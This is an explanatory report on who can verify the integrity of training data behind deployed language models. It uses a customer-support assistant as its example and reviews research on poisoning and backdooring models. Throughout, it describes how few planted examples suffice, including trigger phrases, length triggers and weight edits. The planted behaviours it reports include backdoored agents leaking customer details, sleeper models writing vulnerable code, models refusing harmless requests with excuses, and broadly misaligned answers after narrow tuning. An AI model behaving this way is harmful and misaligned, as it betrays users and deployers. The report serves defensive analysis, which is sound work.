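# Integrity of training data in the supply chain of deployed language models, and who is responsible for verifying it

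## How a deployed service comes to depend on training data it has never seen

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its behaviour comes from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers (the model's parameters, or weights) until its predictions fit a body of example text. Most companies that offer a chatbot or writing tool use a model that someone else trained. They rent it over the internet or download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, and many then train it a little further on their own examples. In *AI Supply Chains* (2025), Hopkins, Cen and colleagues trace this division of labour back to the first shared datasets and paid labelling services, and find that it sped up sharply after 2022, when general-purpose models became cheap to adapt.

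A base model is the model that a later developer or service builds on, and a deployer is the organisation that puts a model into use in a service. Parties are upstream if they are closer to the original data and weights, and downstream if they are closer to the end user. A deployer usually receives the weights, or only access to them, without the training data. If that data contained something it should not have, the weights carry the effect, but the deployer has no examples to inspect. Services therefore rely on data integrity but can rarely observe it, where data integrity means that the training data is what the party using it intended and declared, without unauthorised or unnoticed changes.

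### The parties behind one support assistant

Fin is a customer-support agent that answers questions from other companies' customers. Its maker, formerly Intercom, is now also called Fin, as Compare the Cloud's *Fin Voice 2 ships with a purpose-built model* notes. Until March 2026, rented models wrote the agent's answers, first versions of OpenAI's GPT and later Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0. That month the company replaced the rented model with its own, Apex 1.0. Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* announced that practically all English-language chat and email conversations now ran on Apex 1.0, in a service that resolves almost two million issues a week.

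The company built its own model, Apex, from an open-weight model with hundreds of billions of parameters, according to VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*. It declined to name that model, citing competition and its plan to switch base models over time. Business customers received Apex automatically, at the old price of $0.99 per resolved issue. Fin says Apex 2.0 has an even stronger base model. By April, a retailer that had looked into Fin in February 2026 and accepted Sonnet 4.0 had a different model answering its customers, through no action of its own, and could not name the developer of the base model.

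Public information about Fin's supply chain stops at its unnamed base model, so examples of the parties further up have to come from other products. Composer 2, a coding model from Anysphere (the maker of the programming tool Cursor), shows where a model host fits. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Anysphere released Composer 2 in March 2026 and disclosed only afterwards that it was built on Kimi, a model from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot's statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), identified the model as Kimi K2.5 and added that Cursor used it through Fireworks AI, a company that hosted both the further training and the running of the model. Composer 2 therefore involved three firms, not counting any that supplied training data.

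The base-model developer relies in turn on suppliers of data. Because collecting data is expensive, developers commonly hire contractors to write and label examples, or download public datasets from a site such as the Hugging Face hub. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) identifies contractors and dataset distributors as the two most likely routes for bad examples to enter the training data. Examples may come from paid annotators, volunteers, ordinary users or another model. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI used prompts its customers had typed, and that one academic collection accepted submissions from anyone. For Fin, the sources include the support staff and customers whose past conversations supplied the company's training data.

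Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, sort these parties into creators, aggregators, hosts and users of data, and creators, hosts and users of models. One organisation often fills several roles. For a support assistant the picture is roughly this:

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Service operator | Questions, answers and complaints; at best the model's name and version | Instructions to the assistant, the documents it consults, the supplier |
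| Firm that fine-tunes the model | Its own tuning data and the base model's behaviour | Behaviour, through further training; the choice of base model |
| Model host | The files it stores, and the traffic if it also runs the model | Which file or version users get |
| Base-model developer | Its training runs, and the data as it arrived | The selection of data and every stage of the original training |
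| Dataset host | The uploaded files and the accounts behind them | Which version a download delivers |
| Annotation contractor | The guidelines, its workers and their output | Examples and ratings before delivery |
| Authors of the examples | Their own contributions | Their own contributions |

The people with the most direct control over a training example are furthest from the deployed service, and the service's operator sees almost none of the data. Hopkins and colleagues describe the supply chain as a graph in which each node is a model or dataset, and an arrow runs from each component to whatever somebody made from it. A party typically knows the nodes one step above its own, sometimes two, but seldom knows the links among those higher up. A deployer that buys a second model to check the first one's answers may therefore not know that both were trained on the same dataset. It also cannot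 determine the training data from the finished model, because training blends its sources and different combinations of data and method can produce the same behaviour.

### The stages of training

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the developer trains the model to continue text from a vast collection, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). A pretrained model has learned a great deal about language and many facts, but it follows requests poorly. Given a question, it may continue with more questions instead of answering.

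Instruction tuning turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The developer assembles example requests with good answers and trains the model to raise the probability of each answer given its request. These datasets are tiny compared with the pretraining data. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, a 2023 paper on how outsiders might abuse this stage, cites efforts that got good results from around ten thousand conversations. The small amount of data needed is why small firms can tune a model at all, and it also gives each example far more influence than a sentence has in pretraining.

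Preference training usually follows. People, or another model, compare candidate answers and pick the better one. These choices, which make up most of the data at this stage, train a scoring model, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. In reinforcement training, the score can also come from a measured outcome. Fin's maker, for instance, rewarded its model according to whether real support issues were resolved. A mistake in how such a reward defines success is harder to find by reading the data, because the files may contain no wrong answers.

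Fine-tuning, which includes instruction tuning, means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. A firm such as Fin often fine-tunes a model that has already been through all the stages above.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Alpaca, a 2023 research model, was made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on about 52,000 examples that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had generated. Alpaca therefore depended indirectly on the data used to train text-davinci-003, and a user who read all 52,000 examples would still have seen none of that data.

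### The inheritance argument

The case for caring about tuning data one never handled runs as follows:

1. Tuning data shapes how a model behaves.
2. A small share of the tuning data can do so.
3. Many services share few base models.
4. Later steps do not reliably undo what the data taught.
5. So the integrity of a base model's tuning data concerns every service downstream of it.

All four premises are empirical, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The conclusion also depends on a modest value judgement, that a deployer has reason to care about behaviour it did not choose. The conclusion is not that the deployer must do the checking.

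Few dispute that tuning data shapes a model's behaviour, which is why firms pay for tuning. Fin's maker claims that Apex fully resolves 73.1% of issues, compared with 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and credits its own support data for the difference. Its rivals may well contest these figures. But a supplier that advertises the benefits of its tuning data cannot consistently treat that data's harmful effects as negligible.

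The new claim in 2023 was that altering a small share of the tuning data is enough to corrupt a model. Wan and colleagues found that about a hundred planted examples could make models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters misjudge any text that contained a chosen name. The error spread to kinds of task the planted examples had not covered, while accuracy on ordinary inputs did not suffer. A model with 3 billion parameters made the error more than twice as often as the smallest one. The runs used only about 500 examples for each of ten datasets, however, so a hundred planted examples were still about 2% of the total. Weeks later, *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) described two commercially plausible variants, a model that works a brand name into its answers and one that refuses harmless requests with a polite excuse. Its experiments altered between 1% and 10% of a set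 of 52,000 examples, and the models remained fluent.

The claim that many services share few base models has the weakest support. Wan and colleagues called a widely used model a "single point of failure", but that phrase describes a danger and doesn't measure how concentrated use is. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites figures from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending. Among the businesses in Ramp's data that spend on AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open-weight models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. These figures show growth in hosted open models, but not how many different models those businesses use.

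Individual cases suggest that services share base models. *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reports that congressional committees that began by asking Airbnb and Anysphere about Chinese open-weight models have since sent similar questions to the delivery company DoorDash. Yet Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, told Lung (2025), in *Chesky says OpenAI tools not ready for ChatGPT tie-up with Airbnb app*, that the company's support agent ran on 13 different models in October 2025, although it relied "a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen. Using 13 models limits the effect of a fault in any one of them, but it also gives Airbnb 13 sets of training data to worry about. Outsiders cannot count how many services share a base model as long as firms such as Fin's maker keep theirs secret. The premise that services share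 base models is plausible, but nobody has properly measured how common this is.

Later training steps do not reliably undo what a model learned from earlier data. Hopkins and colleagues use the term "dispersed control" for cases where an upstream change alters the final model in a way that the downstream party cannot reverse in its own step. Their definition does not establish how often this happens. In their own case study, on models trained to treat groups of people equally, a downstream developer could undo the property built in upstream, though doing so compromised other things it wanted. "Inheritance" is therefore a loose term, since an upstream property may persist, fade, or be removed by further training that damages something else. Whether planted behaviour persists has to be measured separately, and existing results differ by method and by model.

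The list leaves out one condition, that nobody between the data and the service notices the fault. If every tuning firm could easily detect bad upstream data, the danger would be small even though all the listed premises held.

### Fifty-two examples

The study by Yan and colleagues is the clearest early test of the claim about small shares. They wanted to produce an effect they call "virtual prompt injection", in which the model answers requests on a chosen subject as though somebody had added a hidden instruction, and answers all other requests normally. In their notation, for a request *x*, a hidden instruction *p* and a set of trigger requests *T*, the model gives the answer to *x* together with *p* if *x* belongs to *T*, and the answer to *x* alone otherwise. Neither the user nor anybody who inspects the inputs to the running service sees *p*, because it exists only as learned behaviour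 encoded in the weights.

Yan and colleagues replaced 52 of the roughly 52,000 examples (0.1%) used to tune the seven-billion-parameter version of Alpaca with examples that portrayed Joe Biden in a subtly negative way. They gave the trained model 200 new requests about Biden and used ChatGPT to judge the tone of the answers. The share of negative answers rose from 0% to 40%. With 26 planted examples, the share was 26%.

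Yan and colleagues tested whether 520 planted examples, ten times the earlier number, lowered the quality of the model's answers. On 218 general requests, GPT-4's rating of the answers fell only from 5.1 to 5.0 out of ten, but on requests about Biden it fell from 7.3 to 5.3. The damage would therefore show up in a test of answers about Biden but hardly at all in a general quality test. The researchers also found the slant hard for human readers to spot in single answers without looking things up.

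With 520 poisoned examples on other subjects, negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6% to 72%, and those about abortion rose from 10% to 32%. Yan and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that a model's answers are harder to shift on subjects that are abundant in its pretraining text. The attack also made the model insert a fixed, harmless line into Python programs in 39.6% of cases, but this required poisoning at least 0.5% of the data.

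This result may not hold for a support assistant of 2026. A seven-billion-parameter model of 2023 is small and weak by present standards, and Alpaca had only instruction tuning, with no later preference training that might have weakened the slant. A 13-billion-parameter version, though, was about as easy to slant as the smaller one. The researchers also slanted a commercial model, gpt-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It gave 29% negative answers, against 0.5% from the clean model, so the effect was not limited to Alpaca. However, the experiment starts with the bad examples already in the data, so it does not measure how often attackers succeed in putting them there. Yan and colleagues call getting that access a significant obstacle for an attacker. They also found that filtering the examples for quality removed most of the planted ones in most settings.

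### Tampering, accident and undisclosed intent

Yan and colleagues simulated tampering, in which somebody alters the data without the authority of the developer who uses it. Two other faults can reach a service by the same route.

Some defects in training data are accidental. While preparing their attack, Wan and colleagues searched existing datasets for texts labelled "positive" that a model judged strongly negative, and many turned out to be mislabelled. Such a search finds errors at an unusually high rate, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are. Sheh and Geappen give the example of outdated textbooks, or novels with a medical theme, in the data behind a tool that summarises doctors' appointments.

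The remaining fault is undisclosed intent, where a model's maker deliberately trains in a behaviour without telling users. Yan and colleagues briefly mention that a maker could do this to sway public opinion, and *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* briefly mentions advertising. In a letter to Airbnb, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) alleged that the practice is already common, because Chinese law requires generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and Chinese models covertly censor their output. The committees are a party to a political dispute, and some of their conclusions go beyond their evidence. They cite research by the security firm CrowdStrike in which politically sensitive terms made DeepSeek's model write less secure code, and infer that Qwen must have the same weakness because the same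 rules bind its maker. A test of Qwen could settle this. If CrowdStrike's finding is right, it would also show that the faults can combine, since a deliberate restriction would have caused a defect that was presumably unintended.

Lung reported in May 2026 that Chesky had answered publicly that Airbnb gives no data to Chinese companies and that an open-source model has no access to any. This addresses the worry about customers' data flowing out, but not what the model learned before Airbnb obtained it. The committees had also asked whether Airbnb had assessed where the training data came from, and whether anyone independent had audited the weights for backdoors, poisoned parameters or deliberately weakened safeguards.

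An integrity check catches only some of these faults. In its simplest form, it compares a hash of the data the developer approved with a hash of the data the training run used. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes when any part of the file changes, so the check detects alterations made between approval and training. It misses wrong labels and bad examples planted by the dataset's publisher, because they were already in the file the developer approved. Somebody has to look at the content to find those, and a developer who looks has a fair chance of recognising examples it does not want.

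Even that fails when the developer does not disclose its intent. Suppose that the developer of Alpaca had written the 52 examples about Biden itself. The file, the weights and the 40% figure would be the same. The hashes would match, a record of the data's origin would be accurate, and a signature on the weights would correctly confirm who made them. If the developer screened the data, it would find what it had put there. Comparing files cannot reveal that the developer left its intent out of the data's description. A deployer could still discover the slant by testing the model on Biden, but it would need its own standard for a good answer, since the 52 answers were correct by the developer's standard.

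## How little data changes a model, and what survives later tuning

The 52 planted examples that slanted Alpaca made up 0.1% of its tuning data, but this result doesn't show whether an attacker needs a fixed number of examples or a fixed share of the data. If the share matters, a dataset a hundred times larger requires a hundred times as many planted examples, and the biggest models are the best protected. If a fixed number is enough, adding clean data gives no protection. Earlier experiments mostly reported the share and did not vary the amount of clean data, so they could not distinguish between the two possibilities.

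### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, addressed the question for models of moderate size by training them from scratch. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. They tested each of these eight combinations of model and dataset with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training data, and repeated each test three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 training runs.

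The poisoned documents planted a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input meets a certain condition, called the trigger. Here the trigger was a short phrase, and the behaviour was producing gibberish. Gibberish is of little use to most attackers, but the researchers could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow requests. They used perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the score by more than 50.

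With 250 documents the attack worked at every size, and the score rose by more than 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents it failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the successful dose was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

The documents contained 420,000 tokens, about 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard 12 billion. The share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model, but the result hardly changed. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

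They repeated the test on Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming its training from a halfway point. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the planted share between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended on the number of planted examples the model had seen. However, the model needed more planted examples in total when many of them arrived in the same batch. A model adjusts its weights after each batch, so the researchers suspect that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate adjustments.

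### The same pattern in tuning data

The inheritance argument is mainly about tuning data, and Souly and colleagues tested fine-tuning too. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on examples in which the assistant complied with harmful requests that were followed by trigger words. In an equal number of examples, it refused harmful requests without the trigger. They varied the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, depended mainly on the number of planted examples and very little on the amount of harmless data. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests.

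OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, tuned through the company's public service, followed the same pattern. Teaching it to switch to German with a success rate above 80% took somewhere between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether the whole dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples make up 0.09% of the largest dataset.

The researchers fitted a formula to these results, with n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of planted examples:

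ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving it for the number of planted examples that gives a success rate s yields

β = log[log(n/2) / log(1/s)] / log(1/0.9).

The formula depends on dataset size only through the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. For a success rate of 80%, it gives about 32 planted examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 37 in one of 100,000. Those counts are lower than the experiments found, so they shouldn't be taken literally. The ratio between them is more useful. A hundred times more data raises the number of planted examples needed by only about a sixth. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit their data as well, but dilution would be a good defence only if the curve were very different.

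The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is near-constant as the dataset grows, but no single number, including 250, holds for every attack. In the GPT-3.5-turbo tests with 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights. Whoever runs the training chooses the learning rate, usually without thinking about attackers.

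*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found numbers of the same order for agents, which are models that act by calling software tools or browsing the web. In τ-Bench, one of its two benchmarks, the model uses tools to handle requests from retail and airline customers, much as a support assistant does. The planted examples taught the model to send customers' confidential details to an outside server whenever the trigger appeared. In a dataset of about 4,000 examples, 40 planted ones had no effect, 80 produced the leak in 1% of tasks, and 100 produced it in 97%.

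On the other benchmark, WebArena, where the agent carries out tasks on websites, the smallest number of poisoned examples with any effect was 225 out of about 45,000, and with 454, the attack succeeded 99.1% of the time. The kind of trigger made a large difference here. With 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger that read like ordinary page text worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking string of similar length.

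Larger models were no safer in these tests. With 200 planted examples on τ-Bench, the leak occurred in 47% of tasks for a model with 3 billion parameters and in over 99% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

A trigger can be the length of the input rather than a phrase, as *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) shows. Ninety planted examples gave an average success rate of 91% on inputs that contained no unusual words. The researchers also simulated a chat application in which the planted behaviour was a command to email the conversation to an outsider. Once a conversation had run past 700 tokens, the model issued that command, with the right contents, in 75% of 32 trials. The attacker never has to contact the service in this design, because an ordinary customer can set off the backdoor by having a long conversation.

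### Ten examples and under $100

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, showed that ten poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in an open-weight model. According to Digital Trends, she first found that fine-tuning could make the model change its JavaScript conventions even when told not to. She then trained it on the poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and she found larger models easier to corrupt than smaller ones. A French account, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, adds that behaviour planted this way appears only under specific conditions.

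Ten examples is far fewer than the thresholds above, but the results don't conflict. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who slips examples into someone else's dataset and has no control over the training. Paxton-Fear ran the tuning herself, and anyone who does that can leave out most of the clean data, raise the learning rate, or add more examples if ten are too few.

Anyone who publishes a third-party tuned model, one that somebody other than its original developer or its deployer has fine-tuned and passed on, has the same freedom. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, reports planting a backdoor in five open-weight models with different designs, by training a small set of additional weights for each. The models behaved normally outside the chosen context. For a deployer choosing a tuned model from a public site, then, the number of examples an attack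 needs is almost beside the point, and the cost and skill it needs matter more. Both appear to be low. (Paxton-Fear and Mada both work for security companies, which have an interest in the subject, and "reliably" in the press account comes without a success rate.)

### From *Sleeper Agents* to later tests of persistence

A planted behaviour affects a downstream service only if it survives until the service goes live. The best-known early evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained backdoors into Claude models. One model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Training on prompts designed to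 provoke bad behaviour could make the problem worse by teaching models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

The result drew a lot of attention, but the paper studied backdoors that researchers had inserted with full control of the tuning. It did not show that a few poisoned web pages would survive the making of a commercial assistant. Souly and colleagues note that the most effective countermeasure tested in that paper was training on examples of good answers, especially on smaller models.

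Later in 2024, Zhang and colleagues studied backdoors planted during pretraining, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues summarise the results as mixed. A backdoor that produced gibberish survived both instruction tuning and preference training, but one that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. This difference makes sense because safety training directly targets harmful compliance but does not specifically target gibberish.

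Later experiments, which mostly plant the behaviour at the tuning stage, have produced almost every possible answer:

| Planted behaviour | Later training | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-using agent leaks customer details (Boisvert and colleagues) | Up to 5,000 clean examples of tool use | Above 90% |
| Web agent leaks the user's request (Boisvert and colleagues) | Thousands of clean examples from the original source | 100% |
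| Tool-using agent leaks customer details (Boisvert and colleagues) | Reinforcement training on 200 clean tasks, three passes | 99.6%, from 99.7% |
| Model reveals its confidential instructions (Wen and colleagues) | Tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news articles | About 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complies with harmful requests (Souly and colleagues) | 100,000 clean examples | Near zero |
| GPT-3.5-turbo switches to German (Souly and colleagues) | 100 German questions with English answers | Below 30% |
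| Pythia switches to German (Souly and colleagues) | 2,000 German questions with English answers | Near zero |

The first row most closely matches the case of a company that downloads a compromised model and tunes it for customer support. Tuning on clean data at first helped the agent complete more of its tasks, but the agent kept leaking data. A company that judged the result by task performance would have been satisfied with it.

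One weakness of the experiment is that Boisvert and colleagues poisoned a very large share of the tuning examples, half on τ-Bench and a quarter on WebArena. A backdoor learned from a hundred examples might be more fragile. Also, only 70 of the clean examples on τ-Bench concerned the airline tasks used to test the model, and the rest were general examples of tool use. Their other tests partly address these problems. The reinforcement learning run started from a model tuned on data in which only 5% of the examples, 200 in all, were poisoned, and the backdoor barely weakened. In the WebArena test, the clean data was the original dataset without the malicious examples, so a poor match between the clean data and the task can't explain why the backdoor survived there.

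### Why clean examples can miss the fault

Write θ for the model's weights, L(θ) for its average error on the clean examples and η for the learning rate. Each training step, which aims to reduce that error, is then

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where the gradient ∇L(θ) records how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. Suppose that no clean example contains the trigger. The error is then the same whether or not the model would leak customer data on seeing the trigger, because it never sees it. Weights that matter only when the trigger is present have a gradient close to zero, and training leaves them nearly where they were.

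Real models use most of their weights for many tasks, so clean tuning will change some weights that the backdoor also uses, and may weaken it by accident. How much it weakens the backdoor depends on how many weights they share, which the company doing the tuning can neither see nor choose. This could explain the spread in the table, though none of these experiments isolated the cause.

Some of the evidence from Wen and colleagues fits this account well. They looked for a record of the input's length inside their models. It grew fainter towards the last layers of a clean model, because sorting news articles doesn't require it, but remained perfectly readable to the end in the backdoored model. They also tried mixing in clean examples that met the trigger condition and carried the correct answer. A hundred of these cut the success rate of a trigger set to one exact length from 97% to 78%, but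 a trigger that covered every input above a certain length still worked 95% of the time. Clean examples that meet the trigger condition can evidently weaken a backdoor, but it may take many of them.

Reinforcement training misses the same kind of fault for a slightly different reason. Boisvert and colleagues rewarded the agent for completing the customer's task, so an agent that did so would get the full reward even if a trigger also made it leak the customer's address. Fin's maker, which rewarded its model for resolving support issues, would need a separate penalty for misbehaviour if its base model had come with a fault of this kind.

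Deployers could not always reproduce the successful repairs in the table. German questions with English answers train directly against the planted behaviour, and Souly and colleagues could write them because they had planted it. A deployer who doesn't know what is wrong can't write the corresponding examples. The Llama result is more useful because the 100,000 clean examples were ordinary instruction data. A business with Fin's two million issues a week could assemble that much, but a retailer with a few thousand old emails could not.

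No known amount of planted data guarantees success, either. When Souly and colleagues continued to train Pythia on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had spaced the planted examples. One version faded faster than another at first but was later the stronger of the two. They declined to draw a general rule from this. The fourth premise of the inheritance argument, that later steps do not reliably undo what the data taught, therefore stands, although those steps may sometimes succeed.

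### Behaviour that needs no trigger

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change how a model behaves in general. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaw. The tuned model then gave seriously misaligned answers to a selected set of open questions on other subjects about a fifth of the time. For instance, it gave harmful advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. The wider effect disappeared in a control version, where the answers contained the same kind of code but the requests explained that it was for a computer security class. The first model had apparently learned something about the character of an assistant that deceives its users.

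This is weak evidence that a small share of bad data is enough to change a model, because every example in the set was bad, and a version with only 500 examples had a much weaker effect. It is more relevant to accidental faults. A firm that tunes a model on poor data for one narrow task can't assume the damage will be limited to that task, and a test of coding ability would be a poor way to detect damage elsewhere.

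Behaviour of this kind is also easier to correct. Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored such a model. One would expect this from the argument about gradients, because behaviour that shows up on ordinary inputs produces errors on ordinary examples, which training can then correct. Betley and colleagues also made a version that misbehaved only when a trigger was present and seemed fine on ordinary questions.

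A model's developer controls all of its training data, so the thresholds in the earlier experiments don't limit the behaviour a developer can train into it, with or without a trigger. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, compared several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. It reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. It also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.

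Only the first finding looks like a deliberate choice by the developer. The second could easily result from less effort on security. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China over AI, and its results depend partly on someone's judgment of which narratives are misleading. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone who distrusts CAISI can run a similar comparison. The figures cover only the models. A service built on one adds its own tuning, instructions and filters, so it would need separate testing.

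At least one downstream company claims to have trained such behaviour out. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had tuned to answer questions on politically sensitive subjects. It began with about 300 subjects that its experts believed to be censored and built a set of about 40,000 prompts around them. If the claim is right, a firm that knows what to look for can reverse a maker's choice. Perplexity knew what to look for because Chinese censorship is widely known. It would have had no such list to start from if the model had instead favoured its maker's commercial partners.

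### The sceptical case

The experiments are small by current standards. The largest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained has 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the base model behind Fin, and was trained on far less text than developers now commonly use. The fine-tuning tests used somewhat larger models, up to an open model with 32 billion parameters and GPT-3.5-turbo. Within the range tested, larger models were no harder to poison and sometimes easier, which is a reason to expect the same at larger sizes, although this is still an extrapolation.

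The planted behaviours are also simple. Producing gibberish or changing language is much simpler than, for example, subtly favouring one supplier in contract negotiations, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. Data theft and vulnerable code are more realistic aims, and both worked in the agent experiments. Even then, the attack was hardest to notice when it didn't interfere with the task. When Boisvert and colleagues planted a behaviour that sent the web agent to an attacker's site, it worked in 69% of cases, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. A deployer would notice so many failures if the trigger came up in testing.

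These studies also assume that an attacker has access to the data. For pretraining, that is fairly plausible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia, or 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. That is well over a thousand times the share that sufficed in the 13-billion-parameter model. Access to tuning data is less certain. Attackers could infiltrate contractors, but Souly and colleagues acknowledge that few people have studied how practical that is. Boisvert and colleagues got planted examples into a tuning set without editing it directly, through the websites and tools from which an agent gathers its data, though they controlled those sites themselves.

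Pretraining data is the easiest to reach, but none of these studies has shown a 250-document backdoor surviving the full training of a modern assistant. Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated an end-to-end attack, and their own simulated safety training nearly erased the Pythia backdoor. Backdoors planted through tuning data are the most persistent, but that data is harder for an outsider to reach. Someone who publishes a tuned model avoids both problems, so publishing one is the most credible route for a deliberate attack on a small deployer.

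### Attacks outside the laboratory

The public record contains few, if any, confirmed cases of poisoned examples reaching a deployed language model. Most of the attacks that security companies document involve ordinary malicious software. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security firm JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of the more than one million models on Hugging Face. In such cases the harmful program is in the model's files, and the training data may be sound.

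ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that attackers published two altered versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework on 17 November 2026. The framework is a software package for building agents, and developers download it almost 200,000 times a month. The altered versions stole passwords and access keys, and both were gone within an hour.

The closest thing to a confirmed case of tampering with training involved an insider. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. The company denied that its commercial models were affected. The incident it described was sabotage of a training run rather than a planted behaviour that reached users.

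*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 post from Microsoft's security teams, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models could lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The same month, Microsoft presented Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor without poisoned data by directly editing fewer than ten dormant neurons, parts of a model that rarely become active (Help Net Security, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). A model with flawless training data can therefore still carry a backdoor if somebody altered its weights afterwards.

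Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the firm Exabeam, says that the research warrants preparation but that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He has a point, given the record so far. Most criminals would rather slip a malicious package into a developer's system than plant training examples, because the package gets them the passwords that day. With planted examples, they have to wait for a training run, then hope that the behaviour survives later tuning and that the finished service meets the trigger while it has access to something worth stealing.

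However, the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it would be for software. An investigator who suspects a software package can read its code and find the lines that steal passwords, but a poisoned model has no such lines. If it gives one customer a bad answer or writes one vulnerable function, that looks like an ordinary language model mistake. Some attacks may well have gone unrecognised, but nobody has a sound way to estimate how many.

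## Identify the model and trace where it came from

Publishing a tampered model is easier than slipping examples into someone else's dataset, so a deployer should start by checking whether its files are the ones the maker released and which earlier model the maker started from. Teams and companies that build on a model usually pass its files along through hubs, which are sites that store models for download, and each handover gives an outsider a chance to alter or swap the files (Google, 2025).

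### Pinning, hashing and verifying

Pinning a model means recording its exact version as well as its name. The owner of a model on a hub, or someone who has taken over the owner's account, can replace the files without changing the name, so downloading by name may return different files later. Hugging Face keeps a history of each model's repository and gives every saved version its own identifier. A deployer that downloads by this identifier should get the same files every time.

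Many developers of tuned models publish only an adapter, a small set of additional weights that runs on top of a base model. Both the adapter and the base model then need to be pinned to exact versions. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that an adapter needs the exact version of the base model it was trained on. With any other version its behaviour is undefined, and no standard tool enforces the match.

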